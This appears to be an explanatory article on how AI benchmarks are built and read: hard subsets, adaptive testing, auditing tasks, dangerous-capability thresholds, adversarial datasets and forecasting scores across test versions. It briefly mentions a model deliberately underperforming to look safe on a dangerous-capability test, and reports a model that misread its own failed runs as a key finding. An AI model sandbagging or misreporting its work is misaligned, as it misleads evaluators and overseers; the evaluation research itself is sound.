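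By the information formula, a question that every current model fails gives almost no information about current models. It becomes useful later, when better models start to get it right. One of the main researchers behind METR's time horizon study writes that METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. HLE followed that course, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now lists the original exam as a legacy test. Its replacement is HLE-Diamond, a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, so neither kind dominates the score.

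### Keeping only the hard part

Extracting a hard subset from an existing benchmark takes less work than writing a new benchmark. The best-known example is GPQA Diamond, which was selected using people's answers rather than a model's. It contains 198 questions that experts in the field got right and most skilled non-experts got wrong, even with web access.

CritPt tests research-level physics, and at its release the best model without tools averaged less than 6%. The revised version has 70 problems, and models may write and run code to solve them. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's main index uses only 40 of the 70, labelled the hard subset, and runs each model on every problem five times.

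How much information an evaluator loses by dropping the 30 easiest problems from a set of 70 depends on the model. Suppose a strong model gets 95% of the 30 easy problems right and 50% of the 40 hard ones, and that all 70 discriminate equally well, with a = 1. The hard problems then supply 10 units of information and the easy ones only 1.4, so dropping the easy ones leaves 43% fewer problems to run and loses 12% of the information. For a weaker model that gets 50% of the easy problems and 5% of the hard ones right, the same cut removes about 80% of the information. A hard subset therefore suits a leaderboard for the best models but is a poor guide to the small, cheap models that many companies use.

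The same index shows how evaluators now combine difficulty with secrecy. Artificial Analysis marks five of its nine tests as private: FrontierCode 2.0, CritPt's hard subset, a test of factual recall and two tests of office work. Together they carry 60% of the weight. EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026) describes this share more loosely, as covering tests with held-out answers as well as tests with private questions. The distinction matters for CritPt because its authors grade submissions on a server they control, which protects the correct answers even from people who have seen the problems.

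### Longer tasks and stricter marking

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made its tasks bigger than those in version 1.1. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code, in codebases that are 25% larger. The tasks also have 43% more blocking criteria, which a solution must meet to get any credit.

Extra requirements lower scores quickly, even when no single step is harder, because a model has to meet all of them to get credit. If a model meets each blocking criterion 93% of the time, independently of the others, it gets credit on 60% of tasks with seven criteria (0.93⁷) and 48% of tasks with ten (0.93¹⁰).

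Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, a prompt might describe a bug in one part of a program without mentioning that the same bug exists in a neighbouring part. A careful engineer would find and fix both.

Among the eight models that Cognition ran on both versions, scores ranged from 43.9% to 54.6% on version 1.1 and from 17.7% to 45.5% on version 2.0, so the spread grew from 11 points to 28. Lower scores alone can't explain the wider spread, because the old scores were already close to 50%, where the information formula is at its maximum for a given discrimination. Either the old average included many tasks that nearly all models passed or nearly all failed, as the thirds of the first version suggest, or these models differ more in thoroughness than in plain correctness. In the second case, the new version measures a partly different skill. SWE-2's drop from third of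 the eight on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0 gives some support to that explanation.

Longer tasks take more work to create, so there are fewer of them. More than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, and version 2.0 has 132 tasks. If we count each task as passed or failed, a score of 45% has a standard error of about 4 points. That is small compared with the 28-point spread, but Claude Opus 5.5's 2.7-point lead over GPT-6 Astra could easily be due to chance.

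### Adaptive testing

All the methods so far give every model the same questions. Adaptive testing, which some computerised admissions exams such as the GMAT use for people, picks each question in the light of the answers so far:

1. The evaluator runs many earlier models on a large pool and estimates a and b for every question.
2. The new model answers a question of middling difficulty.
3. The evaluator updates the estimate of its ability, upwards after a correct answer and downwards after a wrong one.
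4. The next question is the unused one with the highest value of a²P(1 − P) at the new estimate.
5. The test stops once the standard error is small enough.

Matching questions to a model's ability can greatly reduce the number needed. In a pool where every question has a = 1.5 and the difficulties are spread evenly from −4 to 4, an evaluator needs about 60 random questions to measure a model in the middle of the scale with a standard error of 0.3. If every question matched the model's ability, 20 would be enough. The real saving is a little smaller, because the evaluator has to use the first few questions to find the right level. The saving hardly matters for a multiple-choice test that runs in minutes, but it would matter a great deal for agents that work on each task for hours.

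Because the questions are chosen so that every model gets about half of them right, the percentage of correct answers can't be used to compare models. Only the estimate of θ can, and it depends on question difficulties measured with older models. If a new model does well on geometry and poorly on everything else, no single θ describes it, and two models that received different questions may be ranked in the wrong order. The questions chosen most often are also the most likely to leak.

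### Checking the pool

A low score on a hard test can come from bad questions, a badly run test, or a weak model. One check is to have people solve the questions, as ARC Prize did for ARC-AGI-2. On GPQA, experts scored 65% and skilled non-experts 34%, so the questions were solvable but needed expertise. Cognition's researchers solve a random selection of the FrontierCode tasks themselves.

Finding faulty questions takes more effort. Lu and colleagues have each FrontierCode task's author try to cheat by writing a wrong or incomplete solution that still passes. The author then writes a correct solution that differs from the reference, to see whether the marking is too rigid. Four more solutions, aimed at scores from 0 to 100%, test whether the marks distinguish good work from mediocre work. In 80% of version 2.0 tasks, the audits led Cognition to use a reference solution that differs from the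 one the project originally adopted.

AI reviewers help with this work but miss some faults. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, its agents and its human engineers overlapped on the type of fault in 74% of cases, and the agents found fewer than half as many tasks with weak tests as the engineers did. A negative discrimination estimate in the item response model is another warning sign. It means that weak models answer the question correctly more often than strong ones, so the answer key is probably wrong.

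Evaluators also have to let a model use its full ability. Epoch AI gives models a tool for running Python code and up to a million tokens on each FrontierMath question. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every available reasoning setting and reported the best setting. But more reasoning effort doesn't always help. Shahidi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 6.2 points higher at high effort than at low, but gained nothing more at the next setting up.

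The number of questions needed depends on the claim. The METR note estimates that measuring performance at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. The 3/n rule gives the same number for a failure rate of 1%. If the tasks are too similar, the set may lack the kind that the model would fail in real use.

The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%, which is three tasks in a set of 300. If faulty tasks cap every model's score at 98%, the estimated task length at 99% reliability is zero, however good the model is. SWE-bench Pro and the first version of FrontierMath had far too many faulty tasks to meet this standard.

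In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) test reliability with easy questions instead. They chose 544 prompts that are simple to explain, easy for people and surprising for a leading model to fail, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam above them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96–98% of single attempts right, but solved only 85.8% of families on average when every attempt had to succeed. Much of that drop follows from requiring several successes, since a model that succeeds 97% of the time on each of four independent attempts would get all four right 89% of the time. People who rely on a model for thousands of small jobs still need to know the lower figure.

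### Ruling out a dangerous ability

A developer that tests for a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, needs to know whether the model is below some threshold, whatever its rank among other models. The most informative questions are those that separate models just below the threshold from models just above it, so their difficulty should match the threshold rather than the tested model's ability.

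Questions that are easier than the dangerous task itself are often useful. A model that can't do the necessary early steps can't do the whole task, so failure on them is strong evidence of safety. Suppose any model above the threshold would pass at least 80% of these preliminary tasks. Such a model would have less than a 0.3% chance of passing 10 or fewer out of 20. Passing all 20 would not prove that a model is dangerous, because it might still fail the later steps.

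In a ranking, a faulty answer key that marks correct answers wrong often affects all models alike, but in a safety test it makes a dangerous model look safe. Too few tokens, a poor harness or deliberate underperformance by the model would have the same effect. Evaluators therefore need to draw out the best performance they can, which includes allowing repeated attempts. If a model succeeds at a step 10% of the time and a user can recognise when it does, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the top five models solved every family at least once, which is the relevant figure for a dangerous ability, although they were much less reliable across repeated attempts.

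Tests of this kind stop being useful once models pass them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February 2026, reports that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. Those tests could therefore no longer help rule out a level of autonomy that would call for stricter safeguards. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. These opinions are much weaker evidence than a clear failure on a well-made test, but getting that stronger evidence would have required harder tests to be ready before the model was.

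### Select first, then divide

A benchmark can test the limits of models and still have a hidden set that predicts the public score, if its makers work in the right order:

1. They decide what kind of question the benchmark will contain and collect many more than they need.
2. They apply one screening rule to the whole pool, if possible using models that they don't intend to rank.
3. They check every remaining question and remove or repair the faulty ones.
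4. They fix the pool and put related questions into groups.
5. They assign whole groups at random to the public and hidden sets.

Any rule that the makers add after the split has to apply to both sets.

Shahidi and colleagues automated a version of this. An AI agent writes a query to collect past code changes, then runs models of known relative strength on them. It accepts a benchmark only if every model passes between 10% and 85% of the tasks and each stronger model beats each weaker one by at least five points. The system hashes each task's name, turning it into an arbitrary-looking number that assigns the task to a working set or a 20% holdout. When a check fails, the agent studies the working set and changes the query or another part of the set-up. It is not allowed to use the holdout to guide repairs, but it may draw a new holdout if a new query changes the whole pool.

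The holdouts were too small to confirm much. In one benchmark, the best model passed 67% of the 96 working tasks and 86% of a holdout of about 24, a difference of roughly two standard errors. Shahidi and colleagues therefore kept the finished queries unchanged and drew new pools totalling about 550 tasks. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on the new tasks, 65.8% to 60.5%, although the agent had used only Claude models to select the tasks.

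Kelly and colleagues split their finished exam into a public part and a hidden part, using stratified sampling to keep the mix of question types similar in both. They released about 20% of the prompts, or roughly 109. A score of 97% on those prompts has a standard error of at least 1.6 points, which is precise enough for a developer to notice a serious problem on the hidden prompts but not to tell the top five models apart.

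## What scores on adversarial and task-specific sets predict

Suppose Models E and F each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both fail the same 200 questions, and each also fails 100 that the other gets right. A publisher who wants a harder test keeps only the 300 questions that E failed. If both models repeat their answers, E scores 0% and F scores 33%, although they did equally well on the full set. If the publisher had instead kept the 300 questions that F failed, F would score 0% and E would score 33%.

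Keeping every question that at least one of Models E and F failed leaves 400 questions, and each model scores 25%. This treats E and F equally, but adversarial sets like this one favor later models, because nobody selected the questions using those models' mistakes. Suppose Model G comes out later, also gets 70% of the full set right, and makes mistakes unrelated to those of E and F. It will score about 70% on the 400 questions, almost three times as high as E and F, even though all three models score the same on the full set.

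The selection also affects models related to the one used for screening. Suppose the publisher screens the questions with an older model from E's developer, which makes many of the same mistakes as E. The older model fails 300 questions: 180 that both E and F fail, 80 that only E fails, 20 that only F fails, and 20 that both answer correctly. On these 300 questions, E scores 13% and F scores 33%. The test favours F by 20 points even though the publisher used neither model for the screening.

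### When answers change between runs

Language models often answer the same question differently on another attempt. Suppose E always solves 500 of the 1,000 questions, always fails 100, and has an even chance on each of the other 400. It still averages 700 correct answers. In one run, it fails those 100 and about 200 of the 400. If the publisher keeps the 300 failed questions and runs E again, it will solve about half of the 200, so its score on them rises from 0% to about 33% although the model hasn't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When someone picks out unusually bad results, the next results tend to be closer to average.

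A developer can easily mistake this for progress. If a company collects 300 questions that its model failed and tests an updated model on them, the update may get a third of them right by chance. The company can check for this by running the old version again on the same questions. If the old version now scores 33% and the update scores 45%, the update has gained about 12 points. Stricter screening also reduces the effect. If the publisher keeps only questions that E fails five times in a row, about 12 of the 400 uncertain questions remain, and E's next score is about 6%.

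Testing an update only on questions the old version failed can't show whether it now fails questions the old version got right. If the old version answered 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, an update that solves 135 of the 300 failures but misses 140 of the other 700 gets 695 right, slightly fewer than before.

### Adversarial NLI

The best-known studies of adversarial sets date from around 2020 and used much smaller language models than today's. Many of them used natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely true, definitely false or neither. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid people to write statements that would fool a model:

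1. A writer gets a passage and one of the three answers, and writes a statement for which that answer is correct.
2. If the model answers correctly, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds.
3. If the model answers wrongly, two other people check the intended answer, and a third decides if they disagree.
4. Only confirmed failures go into the test set.
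5. The researchers train a stronger model, partly on the new data, and start another round.

One passage defined melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The writer claimed that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model labeled this claim true.

The writers tried to fool BERT, a 2018 Google model, in the first round and versions of RoBERTa, a stronger Facebook model, in the second and third. The table shows the accuracy of both models when trained only on two ordinary NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI. Guessing gives about 33%.

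| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| MNLI | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Round 1, written to fool BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| Round 2, written to fool RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| Round 3, written to fool RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on both ordinary tests and far higher in the first round, but lower in the second and third rounds, which targeted it. It trailed by 3.5 points in the second round, which is less than two standard errors, and by 6.7 points in the third, which is almost four. The writers attacked a version of RoBERTa trained on more data than the one in the table, so the weaknesses they found were shared by the whole family of models.

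These scores also don't show how often the writers succeeded. In the second round, the attacked model disagreed with the writer on 17% of attempts, and checkers confirmed about half of these as the model's mistakes. The model therefore handled between 83% and 92% of the attempts correctly, yet it scored 19.3% on the test set made from them. That score mostly reflects the rule for keeping questions. It was above 0% because Nie and colleagues had trained several copies of the model and picked one at random for each attempt, so another copy could sometimes answer a question that had fooled the first. The writers' success rate per attempt predicts how often similar writers would fool the same model under the same rules.

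Nie and colleagues wanted to add a new round whenever models caught up. Facebook researchers later built Dynabench, an online platform where people write questions meant to fool a live model, to make such collection continuous. New rounds keep a test difficult, but they make its scores hard to compare over time. After training on data from all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 73.8% on the first round and 44.4% on the third. A reader who took these for successive results on one benchmark would think the model had become much worse.

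### How much of the difficulty comes from selection

One experiment helps separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that fool it. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) gave crowdworkers short Wikipedia passages and asked for five questions on each. They randomly assigned the workers to three groups. One group earned a 15-cent bonus for each question that fooled the model BERT, another earned the same for fooling ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model to fool.

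The table shows how often BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on the same older set of questions, gave exactly the expected words.

| Questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Validation questions from the older set | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| New questions, with no model to fool | 32.5% | 32.7% |
| New questions written to fool BERT, whether or not they did | 29.6% | 28.6% |
| Only the questions that fooled BERT | 0.0% | 7.3% |

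BERT's score fell by 41 points when new people wrote the questions without trying to fool it. Some of this drop may have come from the new writers choosing differently where an answer begins and ends, since a more lenient measure fell by only 31 points. The passages may also have been harder than usual, because Kaushik and colleagues kept only those with at least one question that had fooled BERT. When writers did try to fool BERT, its score fell by only another 3 points, about 1.5 standard errors. Keeping only the questions that fooled it removed the remaining 30 points, leaving a score of zero. RoBERTa also did badly on these questions, so most of them weren't difficult for BERT alone.

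Kaushik and colleagues mainly studied whether adversarial questions make good training data. BERT trained on questions that had fooled it did significantly worse on 9 of 12 outside test sets than BERT trained on an equal number of ordinary new questions. On a set of biomedical questions, for example, it scored 23.5% rather than 35.1%. But RoBERTa did better on older adversarial sets after training on the questions that had fooled BERT than after training on the ordinary ones. On a set that targeted RoBERTa itself, it scored 21.9% rather than 12.8%.

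This suggests that adversarial questions have more in common with one another than with ordinary questions. The bonus may partly explain this, because it gave workers a reason to repeat whatever had worked. In samples of 100 questions, 18 of those written against BERT required reasoning about numbers, compared with 7 of the ordinary ones. Workers also asked BERT fewer questions about people and dates, which it probably answered well. A gain on one adversarial set is therefore better evidence of a gain on another than of a gain in ordinary use.

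### Filtering an existing test

A publisher can also make an adversarial set without writing new questions, by removing existing ones that are easy for a chosen model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined this approach with 18 models and four language benchmarks in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Their filter uses one model, the adversary, to turn each question into a list of numbers. It trains many simple classifiers on these lists, removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats this on the rest. Phang and colleagues used each of the 18 models in turn as the adversary and tested all 18 on the remaining questions.

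Filtering with a stronger adversary generally left harder questions. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The ranking also changed with the choice of adversary, but much of that change could be chance. If 18 models score between 35% and 45%, neighbouring scores are on average 0.6 points apart, while the standard error of each score would be 1.5 points if 1,000 questions remained. On two tests of common sense, where most scores stayed well above guessing, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied.

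When the tested model and the adversary came from the same original model, the tested model fell several places in almost every case and never rose, which chance can't explain. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. The same bias affected Model E when the publisher screened questions with an older relative of that model.

The filter also favoured questions on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each question in the two NLI benchmarks, and the stronger the adversary, the less they agreed on the questions that remained. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether such questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found a similar problem among the tasks that o3 often failed.

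Phang and colleagues advise against using the adversary's own score to measure how hard a set is. They also suggest filtering with several models, which might spread the disadvantage more evenly but wouldn't fix the labels. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so the effects may be larger or smaller for current models. However, the arithmetic of Models E and F applies to models of any size.

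### What adversarial sets are good for

In *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Samuel Bowman and George Dahl argue that adversarial collection guarantees low scores for current models without making the benchmark a better measure of the ability in question. It can remove whole kinds of question that the model used as the adversary already answers well, even if the task depends on them. It also rewards developers for building models that make different mistakes from the adversary, even if they don't make fewer, so a model could top the leaderboard for this reason alone. Bowman and Dahl would rather put the effort into better-designed questions, more reliable labels and larger test sets.

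Defenders of adversarial sets value them mainly for finding weaknesses. A random sample contains few examples of any unusual kind of question, so it is a poor measure of how a model handles them. An expert's analysis of 500 questions from the first round of Adversarial NLI found that 38% (about 190) involved numbers or quantities. If such questions made up 1% of an ordinary test, the test would need 19,000 questions to provide as many. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, hand-coded the development sets of all three rounds by type of inference to find out which types each model failed.

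Training on adversarial data repaired some of these weaknesses. When Nie and colleagues added their adversarial data to RoBERTa's training, its accuracy on a separate test of numerical reasoning rose from 62.1% to 80.6%, though its accuracy on negation stayed at about 62%. The adversarial questions had therefore exposed at least one weakness that existed outside the adversarial set. Their labels were also fairly clean, because people had checked every test question, and the expert considered only 3–4% of the questions ambiguous or debatable.

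The two sides are mostly arguing about different uses. The defenders have a strong case for using adversarial sets to find out what to fix, since a biased selection does little harm there. Bowman and Dahl are right about ranking models and estimating their accuracy, and the evidence from Phang and colleagues supports them. The bias still matters for Humanity's Last Exam, where a model closely related to one the makers used for screening may be at a disadvantage.

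### Epoch AI's test on its own work

A general benchmark may poorly predict results on a task-specific set because the set's tasks all come from one job, even if its makers chose them without looking at any model's answers.

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, even though the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

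*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% in an earlier round in October. Their general index scores were also close, at 164 for Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Models with similar overall scores can have opposite strengths. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A lead in software engineering doesn't easily explain the gap in November, since Fable 5.1 had such a lead in October and only tied on Epoch AI's work.

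The 17-point gap is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the October round had 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles. If the November round had the same number, the gap would be statistically significant only when the standard deviation of the difference between the two models across tasks was less than about 25 points. A standard deviation that large is plausible for such varied work.

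A score of 65% means that the model's work met 65% of the items on the grading list, not that 65% of tasks were good enough to use. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a small token budget that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every piece of work in that round if an employee had submitted it. In November, neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Fable 5.2 completed any task acceptably. The 17-point gap between their scores matters more to a manager who wants drafts for people to correct than to one who wants to hand over whole tasks.

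The October test also had a selection effect. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on it as a twelfth task, its average would have been 68%. One removal makes little difference, but if Epoch AI drops each task as soon as a model can do it, the average may stay near 65% for years while models take over more of the work, because the test would cover only the work still left to people.

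### Two work tests with different winners

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, built another test of professional work, GDPx, from 206 tasks in 11 fields. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, chose fields where they expect the most capable models to earn the most, such as chip design, finance and biology, and left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model at launch scored only 12%. By late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but considered it bad at software engineering.

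Both results can be right, because the tests sample different work. A chip designer has more reason to look at GDPx, and a small research institute at Epoch AI's test. For either reader, results by field, if available, are more relevant than the overall average, but they are less certain because they cover fewer tasks. If GDPx's 206 tasks were divided evenly among its fields, each field would have about 19. A score of 12% on 19 pass-or-fail tasks has a standard error of 7.5 points, compared with 2.3 points for the same score on all 206.

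### When a narrow test is the better predictor

A narrow test predicts better than a general one when its tasks are a fair sample of the intended use and there are enough of them. Suppose the water-treatment plant from the first section wants to predict how well a model will answer its technicians' questions. It draws 40 questions at random from last year's log, and the model gets 70% right, with a standard error of 7.2 points. A general science benchmark has a much smaller standard error, but suppose its score typically differs from accuracy on the plant's questions by 15 points. Then the 40 questions predict better, and even 10 would do about as well as the benchmark. If the typical difference were only 5 points, the plant would need about 84 questions to match the benchmark.

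Buyers seldom know how large this difference is. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 surveys of evaluation problems in machine learning and concluded that researchers still understand little about how results on one dataset relate to results on another. They distinguish an abstract task, such as answering science questions, from the dataset and metric used to measure it. Many datasets can represent the same task, and progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on another.

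Questions taken from real work can still be an unrepresentative sample, because staff asked for examples tend to remember unusual cases or offer ones that are easy to mark. The plant avoids this by drawing questions from its log and including routine ones in proportion to how often they come up. It should also give the model the documents and tools it would have in use. If the technicians start asking different questions next year, the old sample will be less useful.

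The way answers are marked also has to suit the purpose. Freiesleben and Zezulka say of weather forecasting that a benchmark can guide the choice of a model only if its scores reflect the consequences of the decisions people base on the forecasts. At the plant, a wrong chlorine dose is far worse than a wrong part number, so a model that gets 90% of the questions right but makes its mistakes on doses could be a worse choice than one that gets 80% right and makes its mistakes on part numbers.

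### Reading a low or a high score

The conclusions a score supports depend on how the questions in the set were chosen. The table covers cases where the answer key is correct and the model has a fair chance to show its ability.

| Questions in the set | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| This model's own past failures | Expected from the selection, and no guide to its overall accuracy | The model has improved, or its answers vary between runs |
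| Questions that other models failed | The model shares some of their weaknesses, but may do well on ordinary questions | It lacks most of those weaknesses, but may have others that nobody looked for |
| A fair sample of one job | It will probably do badly at that job, but may do well at another | It will probably do well at that job while the work and the tools stay the same |
| Hand-picked tasks from one job | It can't yet do some real tasks, but they may be a small share of the job | It can do tasks like these, but the rest of the job may be harder |

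None of the adversarial scores can give overall accuracy without a random sample. A buyer with both a general benchmark score and a fair sample of the intended work can usually trust the sample more, unless it is very small.

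## Forecasting a score on another version

A buyer who has a fair sample of the new questions can run the model on them. Often nobody can do this, because the next version isn't finished, its questions are private, or a run costs too much. Evaluators then have to forecast the score from results they already have. The methods below are ordered by how much they assume, from least to most.

### A line through models that took both tests

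The first method needs several models that have already taken both the old test and the new one. The evaluator plots each model's new score against its old score, fits a line, and reads off the expected new score of a model that has taken only the old test. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNet, for example, gives 66.7% for ResNet-152 on the rebuilt test, where it actually scored 67.0%. (ResNet-152 was one of the models behind the line, so this shows a good fit and not a successful forecast.)

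To find out how common such lines are, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 image models on many pairs of tests. They converted every accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ, before fitting the line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + constant.

The conversion removes most of the curve that the 100% ceiling causes in the relationship between old and new scores. Suppose two models that scored 60% and 80% on an old test score 50% and 72% on the new one. For a third model that scored 98% on the old test, a line through the plain percentages forecasts 92% on the new test, while a line through the converted values forecasts 96%.

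The table shows how well the lines fitted. R² is the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Old test | New test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt version | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 0.991 |
| Satellite pictures from 2002–2013 | Pictures from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
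| Wildlife photos | Photos from other cameras, for models first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos | Photos from other cameras, for models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with random noise added | 0.44 |

The worst case was a test of detecting tumours in tissue samples. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on samples from a new hospital, so the old score was no use as a forecast. Miller and colleagues suspect that differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue cause much of the shift. But nobody could have known from the old scores alone that the relationship between old and new scores would hold for the satellite test and fail for this one.

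### Why a line can hold, and how selection breaks it

A small mathematical model from the same paper explains why a line can appear at all. Each example is a list of d numbers. The two classes have centres at μ and −μ, with random noise of size σ around them. A simple classifier scores an example with a list of weights, θ, and its accuracy is Φ(z), where z = θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖). The new test multiplies the centres by α, multiplies the noise by γ, and also moves the centres a distance β in some direction Δ. The classifier's accuracy on the new test is then

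Φ((α/γ) · z + (β/γσ) · cos(θ, Δ)).

The first term gives the same slope, α/γ, for every classifier. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier that is 90% accurate on the old test should be about 82% accurate on the new one. The second term depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. If that direction is random, it is nearly at right angles to any weights chosen beforehand, and the cosine of the angle is about 1/√d. With thousands of features, the second term almost disappears, and all the classifiers lie on one line.

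An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose Δ to point directly against one of them. The cosine for that classifier becomes −1, and its accuracy falls far below the line. This happens when publishers keep only the questions that a particular model failed, and it is the main reason not to extend a line from ordinary tests to adversarial ones.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many features that carry no useful information, can make the relationship between old and new test scores negative, so that models with higher scores on the old test do worse on the new one.

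Evaluators who have the new questions but no verified answers can sometimes still check whether accuracy on the two tests follows a line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) examined how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer. When accuracy on two image tests followed a line, agreement followed one with the same slope and constant. Agreement did not follow a line in cases where accuracy didn't, such as the tissue samples. Evaluators can therefore compute agreement on both tests and treat a scattered plot as a warning that accuracy may not follow a line.

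### Lines for language models

The image models in these studies mostly learned from one shared training set. Language models don't have one, but their scores on different versions of a test have also shown a linear relationship. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models' accuracy on questions in a source language, usually English, with their accuracy on translations. R² was above 0.94 on all three benchmarks, which tested factual knowledge, school mathematics and academic subjects respectively.

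An R² this high can still leave sizable errors, because R² also depends on how much the models' scores differ. If the 20 scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an R² of 0.94 leaves a typical error of √0.06 × 20, or about 5 points. Forecasts with that error can distinguish a small model from a leading one, but not two close rivals.

On the mathematics and academic benchmarks, many newer models lay on a second line, closer to equal accuracy in every language, so a forecaster using the old line would have underestimated their scores in other languages. On the academic benchmark, the median share of a model's source-language ability that carried over to other languages rose from 75% for older models to 93% for newer ones. Bajpai and colleagues chose which newer models to put on the second line so as to minimise the error, which biases the comparison in favour of two lines, but the pattern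 also appeared when they divided the models strictly by date. They can't rule out that translated test questions had leaked into the newer models' training data.

### Linking versions through shared questions

When no model has been tested on both versions, the questions they share, called anchor items, can connect the two versions. Makers of school and admissions exams have long used anchor items because each year's pupils sit only that year's exam.

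The method relies on an item response model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between a model's ability and a question's difficulty. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would change none of these differences, so each version's scale has an arbitrary zero point. An evaluator who fits the two versions separately gets two sets of numbers that can't be compared directly. The anchors fix this:

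1. The evaluator estimates the difficulty of the shared questions on each scale. Suppose they average 0.0 on the old scale and −0.5 on the new one.
2. The questions haven't changed, so the difference must come from the zero points. The evaluator adds 0.5 to every ability and difficulty on the new scale.
3. A model with an ability of 0.8 on the new scale has an ability of 1.3 on the old one.
4. Its chance of answering an old question of difficulty 1.0 is 1/(1 + e^(−(1.3 − 1.0))), or 57%. Without the link, the evaluator would have used 0.8 and got 45%.

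To forecast a whole score, the evaluator averages these chances over all the questions. If the old questions are split equally among difficulties of −1, 1 and 3, the model's chances are 91%, 57% and 15%, and its expected score is about 55%.

The two scales may also differ in their units. If the anchors' difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.0 on the old scale and 0.8 on the new one, the evaluator first multiplies the values on the new scale by 1.25. The anchors' average then becomes −0.625, so the evaluator adds 0.625, and the model's ability becomes 1.625 instead of 1.3.

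### How anchor items fail

Leaked anchors are the most serious danger. Suppose the benchmark has 20 anchors, and 10 of them are in the training data of the models used to calibrate the new version. Those models answer the 10 correctly more often, which makes each look easier by, say, 1.0. The anchors' average on the new scale falls from −0.5 to −1.0, so the evaluator adds 1.0 to every ability instead of 0.5. The model at 0.8 moves to 1.8, and its forecast on the question of difficulty 1.0 rises from 57% to 69%. Every other model on the new scale is also rated 0.5 too high, even if it was not trained on the leaked questions.

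Comparing the anchors one by one can expose a partial leak. If ten of the 20 had leaked, those ten would have shifted by 1.5 and the others by 0.5, and the evaluator could drop the leaked ones. If all 20 had leaked to the same degree, the comparison would not expose the leak, because they would all have shifted by the same amount, as they would if only the zero point had moved. Anchors are therefore safest in a private set, although each one has to be used at least twice.

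Anchors also have to pose the same task in both versions. A question with a corrected answer key is in effect a new question, and an unchanged question becomes easier if models may now use a calculator. A link based on few anchors is imprecise. If the shift varies between anchors with a standard deviation of 0.6, ten anchors give the link a standard error of 0.19, enough to move a forecast near 50% by almost 5 points.

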